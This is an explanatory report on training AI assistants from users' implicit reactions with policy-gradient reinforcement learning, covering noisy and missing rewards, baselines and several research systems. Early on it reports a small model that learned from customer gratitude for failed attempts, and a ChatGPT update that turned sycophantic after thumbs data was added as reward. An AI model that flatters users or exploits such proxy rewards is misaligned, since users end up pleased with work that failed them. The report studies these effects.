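# Learning from users' implicit reactions: noisy and missing rewards in online policy-gradient training

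## How a user's reaction can train an assistant

Learning from implicit reactions means training an AI assistant on how people respond to it in ordinary use, such as by sending an annoyed reply, leaving a heart emoji, or keeping a line of code it suggested. The usual alternative is to ask users or paid annotators for a judgement. Search engines and recommender systems have long trained on clicks, and developers of text classifiers, chat assistants and coding assistants have more recently tried training on their users' reactions. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score for how well the action went, and adjusts to get higher scores.

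Suppose a user emails a scheduling assistant that something has come up on Tuesday and asks for Thursday instead. The assistant cancels the Tuesday meeting and notifies everyone invited. The user's next message begins, "No, I wanted it moved. Now people think it's off." That message more or less amounts to a low rating, though nobody asked for one, and a developer could use it to make the assistant slightly less likely to cancel when a similar email arrives. Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *NARLE*, built a system of this kind, which rewarded an email assistant according to the emotion in the user's reply.

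Four things connect the lost meeting to the change in the model: how well the assistant served the user, how the user reacted, how software interpreted the reaction, and what reward was used in training. The developer cares about the first but controls only the last two.

There are two ways a user's reaction can fail to reflect how well the assistant did. The user may rebook the meeting by hand without saying anything, or may be pleased with a bad result, most simply because they can't see that it is bad. If the assistant had cancelled the meeting and then written "Done, see you Thursday", the user would probably have thanked it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found this in a customer-service simulation where customers saw the conversation but not the database behind it. A small model fine-tuned itself each night on the attempts that customers seemed happy with, and 80% of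 those attempts were failures that the customer had thanked it for. The software that judged the reactions classified them correctly, but the customers didn't know the attempts had failed. Users may also be pleased with a bad answer because it flatters them. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in the April 2025 ChatGPT update that turned sycophantic, and lists this among several changes that may have contributed.

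Software can misinterpret a user's reaction. An early version of Kongsilp's reader classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9, though the second sentence suggests that the assistant hadn't helped. Software can also get the tone right but mistake what the reaction is about, since someone who sounds cross in an email may be cross about the traffic. In the formal account given by Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a "translation algorithm" therefore has to produce both a target (the piece of behaviour the reaction is about) and a value from the raw observation.

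That value is the reward, which in the scheduling case might be −1 for annoyance and +1 for thanks. Developers must also assign a value to silence, but they disagree on what it should be.

### Implicit reactions and explicit ratings

An implicit reaction is something a user does or expresses after the assistant acts, without being asked for a judgement, that lets one infer approval or disapproval. An explicit rating is a judgement the user gives on request, such as stars or a survey answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an implicit reaction. A user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user replies that they said YES or NO only. The user replies to get the answer they wanted, not to grade the model.

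Button taps are harder to classify as implicit or explicit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and call it an implicit signal. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, count thumbs-up and thumbs-down as explicit feedback, and reserve "implicit" for signals like mouse movements and gaze. The labels differ even though users tap both the heart and the thumbs without being told to.

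The disagreement mostly goes away once we separate two questions, as Metz and colleagues do. The first is whether the user deliberately expresses a verdict in a form that needs no interpreting. The second is whether the user volunteers the verdict or the system requests it. An unprompted thumbs-up is deliberate and volunteered, so it is explicit by the first criterion and implicit by the second. The definitions above use the second, so they count the unprompted thumbs-up and the heart as implicit reactions, and the answer to a "Was this helpful?" pop-up as an explicit rating.

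The two questions also correspond to two different problems with the reward: it can be misread, or it can come from an unrepresentative sample. A heart is easy to interpret, but users choose when to leave one. Han and colleagues saw hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often at the friendly close of a conversation. Metz and colleagues point out that a volunteered thumb probably signals a strong opinion, which makes it a poor sample of opinions in general. Complaints in the next message are less selective because users make them while trying to get something done, but they are harder for software to interpret.

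### Why developers want these signals

One reason to learn from users' implicit reactions is that annotators are expensive. Zhou and colleagues note that this expense recurs because the emails people send change from year to year, so a classifier trained on a fixed labelled set needs periodic retraining on fresh labels. Asking users for feedback is cheaper but yields little. Chang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests lower satisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is also motivated by the concern that asking can disrupt the conversation.

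Reactions, by contrast, accumulate without anyone asking for them. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or rejects. The model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the point to any software agent, pointing out that every action is followed by something that carries information about it, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a changed screen.

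A steady stream of feedback also helps an assistant adapt to change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system that still receives a reward signal should never stop learning, because its situation keeps changing. Some changes are external, such as new versions of programming libraries. The people in charge also revise what they want, and some inputs are new to the system. The system can cause change too, as when a recommender keeps pushing one kind of content and alters its users' tastes.

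Outsiders tend to overlook privacy as a reason to learn from users' reactions. Zhou and colleagues write that people aren't allowed to see most user data in a commercial email assistant, so annotators can't label it. Software can compute a reward from a reply without any employee reading it. This is a fairly narrow kind of privacy, since the mail still shapes the model. Kongsilp's setting offers more privacy because the model is small enough to learn on the user's own device, so the interactions never need to leave it.

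Han and colleagues add a less practical argument, that a signal from users should be closer to the goal because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They qualify this claim by describing the heart as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for satisfaction.

### The policy-gradient update

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. Write x for the context (here the incoming email), a for the action, and π(a|x) for the probability the policy gives that action. The probabilities depend on the model's adjustable parameters, θ. The reward R is the number assigned to the action, and training tries to raise its average, J. The direction in which to move θ is the gradient

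∇J(θ) = E[ R × ∇ log π(a|x) ],

where E is an average over incoming emails and over the actions that the policy draws for them. The term ∇ log π(a|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the reward sets how far.

For a single email x, the average reward is the sum over actions a of π(a|x) × R(a). Only π depends on θ, so the gradient of the sum is the sum of R(a) × ∇π(a|x). By the chain rule, ∇π = π × ∇ log π, so the gradient equals the average of R(a) × ∇ log π(a|x) over actions drawn from π. The developer can therefore estimate the gradient from the observed rewards, without differentiating the user's reaction or knowing why users get annoyed.

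REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, replaces the average with a single sample. The policy draws one action, the action receives a reward, and the parameters change by η × R × ∇ log π(a|x), where η is the step size. In a chat assistant, the action is usually the whole reply. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time), and that in the basic method a single reward applies to all of them. One irritated message therefore lowers the probability of the good sentences in a reply along with the bad one.

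The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the policy that is about to be updated. After each update, the existing interactions come from an older version of the model. Developers can reweight slightly old data by the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, but this correction becomes less reliable as the versions differ more. Cursor addressed this by collecting new data quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a new version to users and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

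### One update by hand

Suppose the policy can take two actions, cancel and move, and keeps a score for each. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The policy samples "cancel", the user complains, and R = −1. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the explicit REINFORCE update for a softmax policy. The score of the chosen action changes by η × (1 − π) × R, and the score of every other action changes by −η × π × R, where π is that action's own probability.

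With η = 0.1:

- cancel: 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.05
- move: 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1) = +0.05

The new probability of cancelling is e^(−0.05) / (e^(−0.05) + e^(0.05)), or about 47.5%, and the new probability of moving is 52.5%. With η = 1, the same complaint would have cut the probability of cancelling to about 27%. With the original η, if the software had misread the annoyance as thanks, R would have been +1 and the probability of cancelling would have risen to 52.5%.

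The probability of "move" rose here because probabilities must add up to one, not because anyone approved of moving. If there were a third action, "ignore this email", and all three started at a third, the same complaint would lower the probability of cancelling to 31.1% and raise the other two to 34.4% each. An annotator who labelled the email "move" would have identified the right action and ruled out the other two. A user's reaction scores only the action the assistant took, so the assistant has to try the other actions to get feedback on them.

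This makes a mistake slow to correct when the policy gives it a high probability. If the two-action policy starts with a 99% probability of cancelling, one complaint lowers that to 98.998%. If it instead tries moving and gets +1, the probability of cancelling falls to about 98.8%. The two cases contribute equally to the expected change in the scores, because the larger step happens only about once in a hundred emails.

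Mei and colleagues prove that under this rule the policy still converges almost surely on the best action, even if individual rewards are noisy, provided that rewards are bounded, no two actions have the same average reward, and the constant step size is small enough. The best action here is the one with the highest average recorded reward. If misreading or misplaced gratitude makes cancelling score higher on average than moving, the policy will almost surely converge on cancelling under the same conditions.

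### Why a baseline is normally harmless

In practice, developers rarely use R as it stands. To make updates less erratic, they subtract a baseline b, such as the average of recent rewards, so that the update depends on whether an action did better than usual. When every action gets a score, the subtraction doesn't change the expected update. The subtracted term is the average of b × ∇ log π(a|x) over the policy's own actions. By the chain-rule step used earlier, that equals b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0. This holds even if the baseline depends on the email, as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

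The earlier example, with two actions at 50% and η = 0.1, shows the effect of a baseline if the reward is now 1 for moving, the good outcome, and 0 for cancelling, the bad one. Without a baseline, drawing "cancel" changes nothing and drawing "move" lowers the cancel score by 0.05, for an average change of −0.025. With b = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are −0.5 for cancelling and +0.5 for moving, so the cancel score falls by 0.025 whichever action the policy draws. The baseline keeps the average change the same and here removes all the variation around it.

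A baseline can change the course of learning even when it leaves the average update unchanged. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues ran a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting this baseline makes even the bad action's reward positive, so the policy reinforces whichever action it takes. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse action. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps when it draws an unlikely action. For the plain version, they prove a convergence result instead. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly shows that a good baseline helps the natural policy gradient mainly by making the updates less aggressive, since their variance stays unbounded with or without one.

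Implicit reactions can break the condition that every action gets a score. Suppose users complain about cancelled meetings but say nothing about moved ones, and the developer updates only on emails that drew a reaction. The baseline b is then subtracted only for "cancel", so its terms no longer add up to zero, and the choice of b alone pushes the policy toward one action or the other.

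## Turning a reaction into a reward

Every update so far started from a numerical reward such as −1, but users supply messages, facial expressions and clicks. Converting a reaction into a reward takes five steps: capturing the reaction, deciding whether it concerns the assistant, deciding which action it concerns, classifying it, and assigning it a number.

Suppose the scheduling assistant had also attached an agenda to the notice cancelling the Tuesday meeting, and the user replied as before, "No, I wanted it moved." The software stores the reply with the original email, the action, and the probability that the policy gave that action, which any later correction for old data will need. It then checks that the complaint is about the assistant and not, say, about a client who pulled out. The next step is attribution, which means choosing which action to credit or blame. The user is unhappy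 about the cancellation, not the agenda, so the cancellation gets the blame. A classifier then labels the reply as disapproval, and the developer's conversion rule turns disapproval into −1.

The rule for converting reactions into rewards is a guess about how much a complaint should count, and a bad guess can be worse than ignoring reactions. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to imitate a coding assistant's past responses, with less weight on the ones that engineers had rejected. With a weight of 0.8 on rejected responses, the model averaged 44.4% on three software-repair benchmarks, compared with 41.8% when every response counted equally. The score fell to 35.1% at a weight of 0.5 and was 37.2% at 0. The Qwen Team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain a lot worth imitating. The experiment used imitation rather than policy-gradient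 training, but developers face much the same choice about how much a rejection should count in both.

Responses that get no reaction also need a reward. Han and colleagues label a response 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise, so a response that annoyed the user gets the same label as one the user found useful but didn't heart.

### Comparing the signals

Reactions differ in how often they occur, how soon they follow the action, and how easily software can misread them. The two percentages in the table come from Han and colleagues' chatbot and from the coding conversations in *The Verification Horizon*. The other entries are inferences from how people produce each signal.

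| Signal | Frequency | Delay | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Continuous while a camera is on | A few seconds, sometimes in anticipation | A smile can mean pleasure, amusement or frustration |
| Voice | Whenever the user speaks | Up to one turn | The tone may be about something else |
| Wording of the reply | About 23% of later replies to a coding assistant contain a verdict | One turn | A new request can look like a correction |
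| Emoji | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages | Soon after reading | The verdict is clear, but not which part of the message earned it |
| Leaving | Once per conversation | End of the conversation | The user may have finished or given up |
| Accepting or editing the output | Nearly every suggestion the user sees | Seconds for accepting, possibly days for editing | The user may accept a draft only to rewrite it |

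The most frequent signals are mostly the hardest to interpret. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Time spent on a page is no clearer a signal, because it also depends on the page's topic, readability and length. In another study the paper cites, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, so a developer who gives every click the same reward would conclude that older users are much better served.

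### Learning what a face means

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had software learn from data how facial reactions relate to reward, whereas several earlier systems treated a smile as praise. EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from the observer's face. In the second, people watch an agent whose rewards the software doesn't know, and the software uses the network's predictions instead. The network receives no information about the task, so in principle developers can reuse it for a different task.

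The training task was a simple game, Robotaxi, in which a taxi drives around an 8-by-8 grid. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three episodes each. To make them care about the outcome, the researchers gave each person $12 in poker chips, charged $4 per episode to lease a taxi, and added or removed chips according to the taxi's score. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, and did not ask them to teach the taxi through facial expressions. The taxi drove erratically by design, choosing at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars.

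Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured squares and ranked the three object types by how the observer seemed to feel about them. Kendall's τ measured the accuracy of their rankings. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for guesses. The average score was 0.21. Five of the six scored above 0, but only one, at 0.57, was clearly better than chance. The faces apparently contained enough information to rank the objects, but most people couldn't extract it reliably.

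The network used facial muscle movements and head motion, which existing software extracted from the video. On episodes not used in training, its rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Gestures that the researchers labelled by hand contributed to this result, which was weaker without them (p = 0.02).

For the second stage, ten new observers watched a taxi that updated its estimates about the objects from their live reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than random driving would have, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to optimal driving. The test was informal because the pandemic had led the researchers to run it at home with unpaid friends. The researchers also applied the Robotaxi network to the reactions of 14 original participants who had watched a robot arm sort drink cans into a recycling bin. Averaged over all their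 reactions, the network's ranking of eight arm movements had a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034).

These results are good evidence that faces carry information about reward when people watch closely and have money at stake. Cui and colleagues point out that people normally focus on their own tasks, so software would also have to determine whether a frown was about the agent.

### Learning what reactions mean without labels

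EMPATHIC needs a training task with known rewards, which is easy to build for a taxi game but not for one person's private habits. Interaction-grounded learning is meant to work without such a task. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021), a learner observes a context, acts, and then observes some feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal. Each outcome is either good or bad, but the learner isn't told which. It has to find both a policy and a decoder, a function that converts the feedback into a guessed reward between 0 and 1.

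Maximising the guessed reward directly fails because a decoder that labels every outcome good gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore search for the policy and decoder that give the largest gap in guessed reward between that policy and one that acts at random. The method assumes that the feedback depends on the context and action only through whether the outcome was good or bad.

Write V for the share of good outcomes under a policy, g for the average guessed reward after a good outcome, and h for the average after a bad one. Under the assumption, g and h are the same for every policy, so a policy's average guessed reward is V × g + (1 − V) × h. Subtracting the same expression for the random policy leaves

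(V − V_random) × (g − h).

If a decoder scores good outcomes above bad ones, the policy with the largest gap therefore has the highest V, even though the learner never observes V.

The product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if the learner interprets the feedback backwards and adopts a policy that always picks a wrong action. The learner can rule this out only if random actions usually fail. With ten options and one right answer, the correct solution has a gap of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and the backwards one has a gap of (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With two options, such as cancelling or moving a meeting, both gaps are 0.5, so the method can't tell thanks from complaints.

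Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner named each digit, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right and a picture of a 0 if it was wrong, with no indication of what the pictures meant. After 60,000 examples, it named 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that received the actual reward.

The independence assumption holds in that experiment because the researchers designed the experiment to satisfy it. They consider it reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has their own words for approval and disapproval, but not for raw brain signals. It also fails for most written complaints. A user who writes "I wanted it moved" is complaining about a particular action on a particular email, and would have used different words for a different mistake.

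Later versions relax the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) allows the feedback to depend on the action. In its main example, a computer guesses the number a person is thinking of, and a brain scan reflects both the number on the screen and whether it is right. The paper constructs a case in which the 2021 method gives the correct policy a gap of zero with any decoder. Its own method instead learns a separate decoder for each action. Maghakian and colleagues allow users to differ in how they express satisfaction, as long as each user expresses it the same way about all content. In a simulation with 100 users, half used words of approval and disapproval the wrong way round, and the method correctly separated the two groups.

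On production data, however, Maghakian and colleagues found that a version with two levels of reward sometimes maximised plainly negative feedback. Most users ignore most content, so praise and complaints are both rare, and the method couldn't distinguish between them. They added a third level for indifference and a rule that flags some feedback as definitely negative, which in effect brings back a few labels.

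In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) keep the original assumption but train the decoder to satisfy it, and get better results than earlier methods in simulations. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to interactions with several steps and a single reaction at the end. They prove that the average loss relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero with more interactions, if the reaction depends only on the final result and not on the steps that led to it. The reaction of a user who gets the right answer after five irritating clarifying questions would probably violate that condition. The developer also has to supply the value of any dead end where every action turns out equally well or badly, such as a generic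 "I don't know", because that value can't be inferred from the feedback.

When a user complains in ordinary language, a developer can usually have a language model interpret the complaint. Interaction-grounded learning seems most useful for gestures, sounds and other signals that vary from person to person.

### Matching reactions to actions

Timing is the simplest clue to which action a reaction is about, but it is imprecise. In the Robotaxi recordings, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early ones presumably occurred because observers could often see a crash coming. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict how good each move was, but failed. They suspect this is because the observer's face looks nearly the same from one moment to the next, while the correct label changes.

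MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds while a trainer gave feedback by pressing buttons on a game controller. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the training algorithm, COACH, applies each button press to the action from six steps earlier. It also spreads the feedback over the actions before that one with an eligibility trace, a running sum of the ∇ log π terms that is multiplied by a constant factor at each step, so older terms count less. With a factor of 0.95, an action two-thirds of a second older gets 36% as much credit. The trainer could also give a stronger reward that used a factor of 0.9999, so an action 20 seconds older still got 94% as much.

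Attribution is harder in conversation, where one rating may cover half an hour of talk. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) developed GELI, a method that uses facial expressions to spread such a rating over individual turns. They used recordings of 1,656 video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average and ended with a survey question about how positive or negative the participant had felt. In this report's terms, the survey answer is an explicit rating and the facial expressions are implicit reactions.

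GELI trains a reward model that reads the text and gives each utterance a score. One part of the training objective pushes the sum of the scores towards the final rating. The rating doesn't determine how to divide the total among turns, since two turns that add up to 10 could be worth 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. When trained on the rating alone, the model mostly gave every turn a similar score. The second part of the objective pushes an utterance's score towards 1 if a classifier labelled the listener's facial expression positive, and towards 0 otherwise. The model uses the video only during training, so it can afterwards score text from any chat.

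Lee and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model, with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They recruited 300 crowd workers to judge the replies on eight measures, and GELI, the combined method, came first on six. When asked whether they would use the chatbot again, raters chose the GELI version 41.7% of the time and the original Llama 2 28.0% of the time. They chose the version trained only on faces 26.0% of the time and the version trained only on final ratings 11.3% of the time, both less often than the original.

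The result suggests that combining the two signals helps, though Lee and colleagues trained each version only once. Raters also chose the real person's reply from the original conversation only 17.3% of the time. Transcribed speech is full of "uh huh", so the raters were probably judging in part how well the replies read as text.

### Feedback depends on what the learner already does

Even a reaction that is correctly classified and matched to the right action doesn't have a fixed meaning. MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two episodes, each participant saw the dog behave badly, acceptably or well. In the third episode, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. Participants rated each step on a slider from punishment to praise, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. The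 first step of that route got an average rating of +9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback behaves like an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in the same situation. Suppose cancelling the meeting is worth 0, asking the user what they meant is worth 0.5, and moving the meeting is worth 1. If the assistant cancels 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time, its average is 0.05, and asking has an advantage of +0.45. If it later moves the meeting 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time, its average is 0.95, and asking has an advantage of −0.45. The user would welcome the question at first but find it annoying once the assistant usually moves the meeting.

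COACH's basic update is REINFORCE with the person's feedback in place of the reward, on the view that the person has in effect already subtracted a baseline. An older method, TAMER, instead treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for that action. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still near a ball, giving it many rapid rewards. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot started to move, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict. In their trials, COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

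If users of deployed assistants react in the same way, a good assistant and a bad one would earn the same average reward once users had got used to them, because the average advantage over a policy's own actions is always zero. In the first case above, it is 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0. The developer therefore couldn't track quality by counting thanks and complaints. Users would also praise behaviour less often once they had come to expect it. As the assistant improved, old reactions would go out of date, since praise for asking a question might come from a time when the usual alternative was a cancelled meeting. A reward model trained on months of pooled reactions would mix old and new standards.

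The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. A dog that repeats its usual route is doing neither better nor worse than expected, so pure advantage feedback would be about zero, yet participants in that group gave −18.3. Participants were also deliberately teaching, and rated every step on request. Someone who just wants an assistant to move a meeting may not adjust their reactions to its track record in the same way.

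### Whether expressions reveal satisfaction

Even a correctly classified expression can be a poor guide to what a person thinks of an event. In the Robotaxi data, smiles were among the most common gestures, but they didn't correlate strongly with good or bad events. Frowns and nods were more informative. Cui and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier studies that used smiles as positive feedback, and might be specific to their setting.

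The finding fits the wider evidence on facial expressions, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. Such a weak correlation can still be useful when averaged over many users, as in the can-sorting test, but it is a poor basis for deciding that one particular user was satisfied.

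Text has a similar problem, because most emotion classifiers learn from labels that other people assigned to the writer's words. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with what the writers themselves reported feeling. Human annotators and language models both often got the writers' emotions wrong, though the models did better. A classifier that scores well on a standard test may therefore only be matching other people's labels, which matters for any system that uses detected emotion as a reward, such as Zhou and colleagues' email assistant.

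The law also treats faces and text differently. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows them, but classes them as high-risk and requires deployers to inform the people concerned. Inferring emotion from the wording of a message falls outside these rules because wording isn't biometric data, although the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do count the way a person types as biometric.

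### When a coding user's reply counts as neutral

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking for a verdict on the work instead of an emotion. The Qwen Team did this with conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous turn, following a long set of written rules. The first message in a conversation is always neutral, because the assistant hasn't done anything yet. A later reply is neutral if the user:

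- adds information, or answers a question from the assistant;
- states a preference for the first time, such as asking for a different login method when they hadn't specified one;
- corrects their own earlier instruction, or changes their mind without sounding dissatisfied;
- moves on to a new task, even if the message starts with "Okay";
- reports an error that the assistant's work didn't cause.

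A reply counts as positive only if it accepts the assistant's output or builds on it. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" is positive because it uses what the assistant produced, whereas "Add a 'remember me' feature" is neutral. An error message from running the assistant's code is negative even if the user adds no comment, and so is a rhetorical question such as "Did you forget to add the index?" A reply that both praises and criticizes the assistant's work is labeled negative.

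Some of these distinctions are subtle. The rules class "Help me change..." as negative because it implies that the existing work is unsatisfactory. But they class "Change 'remember me' to auto-login" as neutral if the user had originally asked for "remember me", since the assistant did what it was told. To label the second message correctly, the labelling model has to take into account what the user asked for earlier.

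The rules also separate what the user expressed from whether it was fair. In one example, a user approves a function that will never stop running, after reading only its first line. The reply is positive, but the labelling model should mark it as unreasonable, and the developer shouldn't use it as an example of good work. In another, a user blames the assistant for failing to read a file that a different program had locked. This check helps when users are pleased with a bad result, but only if the labelling model can detect the fault they missed.

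After the opening messages, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The neutral share is large partly because the rules favour neutral in doubtful cases. The Qwen Team found that on average 60.8% of the replies in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, and took this as evidence that the labels are sound. However, the same model judged both the replies and the success of the conversation from the same text, so its two judgments would probably have agreed even if it had misinterpreted the user.

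## An email assistant rewarded by detected emotion

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft developed NARLE, a system for training an email assistant on users' emotions. Developers did not yet routinely use language models to interpret replies, and NARLE's components are now dated. But the experiment tested emotion as a reward under conditions that a deployed assistant would face, where most users leave no reaction and some reactions are misleading.

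### From an email to an update

In the main test, the assistant had to decide whether each email asked it to modify a meeting, asked it to cancel one, or was unrelated to scheduling. Emails are long and often about several things, so NARLE starts with a filter called ScopeIt, which Suryanarayanan, Patra and colleagues described in *ScopeIt* (2020). ScopeIt encodes each sentence as a list of numbers, combines it with information from the rest of the email, and estimates the probability that the sentence is relevant to scheduling. In its hand-labelled training data, only about one sentence in ten was relevant.

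ScopeIt achieved an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision, the share of selected sentences that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant sentences that are selected. Without information from the other sentences in the email, the score was 0.89. Filtering also helped the software that processed the email next. For example, without a filter, a program that extracts the meeting's length may pick up any duration in the email. Across six such tasks, filtering improved precision by 35% on average without reducing recall.

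NARLE uses modified versions of ScopeIt at two points. The first version keeps sentences that describe the task or give context for it. DistilBERT, a small language model, uses these sentences to assign a probability to each of the three intents. The assistant samples an intent, acts on it and writes back to the user. When the user replies, the second version of ScopeIt keeps sentences that express emotion about the assistant's work, and another classifier labels the emotion positive, negative or neutral. REINFORCE uses these labels as rewards of +1, −1 and 0 to update the intent classifier.

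Suppose the classifier assigns the email about Tuesday's meeting a probability of 60% for "cancel", 30% for "modify" and 10% for "other". It samples "cancel", the user complains, and the reward is −1. If training adjusted the three scores directly with a step size of 0.1, "cancel" would fall to 58.4%, while "modify" would rise to 31.3% and "other" to 10.2%. Most of the lost probability goes to "modify", the second choice. A complaint is therefore more useful if earlier training has made the right answer the second choice, which is one reason to start from a pre-trained model.

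Zhou and colleagues describe no baseline, so a reward of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a neutral reply has the same effect as no reply. They write that the assistant always follows its current policy so that it acts optimally for customers. But sampling from the policy does not always select the best action. If the policy gives "cancel" a 10% probability, the assistant will cancel about one in ten such meetings, even when "modify" is its first choice. The assistant needs some of this variety to learn, but in a live service the resulting mistakes would affect customers.

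### The emotion classifier

To train the emotion classifier, the researchers took private customer emails and inserted emotional sentences at randomly chosen commas, full stops, colons, question marks and exclamation marks. They labelled an example positive or negative if the emotion was about the assistant, and neutral if it was about something else, so that the classifier would learn to ignore, for example, a user's annoyance at traffic.

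DistilBERT classified 94.45% of these examples correctly without the filter and 95.39% with it. The larger BERT model did about as well (94.37% and 95.42%), so Zhou and colleagues chose DistilBERT for its speed. The filter improved the accuracy of all four models tested, but by only 0.45 to 1.51 percentage points. ScopeIt helped much more on the extraction tasks, perhaps because the classifiers could already identify the emotional sentences without filtering.

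These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do on real replies. A sentence inserted after a random comma may be easy to spot because it doesn't fit its surroundings. Real users also complain without emotional wording, as in "I wanted it moved", and the dataset, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, has no category for such complaints. They report no separate test on replies that customers wrote in reaction to the assistant.

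### Three feedback conditions

Zhou and colleagues trained the intent classifier under three conditions. In the first, users react to every email. In the second, they react to 15% of emails. In the third, they also react to 15%, but a third of those reactions are wrong, so out of 1,000 emails, about 100 get a correct reaction, 50 get a wrong one and 850 get none.

When the three-intent classifier started from random guesses, its accuracy improved in all three conditions. With 15% coverage it eventually did about as well as with full coverage. With wrong reactions added, it learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. The researchers then repeated the test with a classifier that had been trained on a limited set of labelled emails and started at about 63% accuracy. The earlier training sped up learning in the two conditions without wrong reactions and improved accuracy in the third.

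The second task had six possible actions, and an email could call for more than one of them. A separate DistilBERT model decided whether to take each action. Only six of the 64 possible combinations were valid. Starting from random guesses, the models reached about 70% accuracy with both full and 15% coverage, and nearly 10 points less when a third of the reactions were wrong. Pre-trained models again learned faster and became more accurate.

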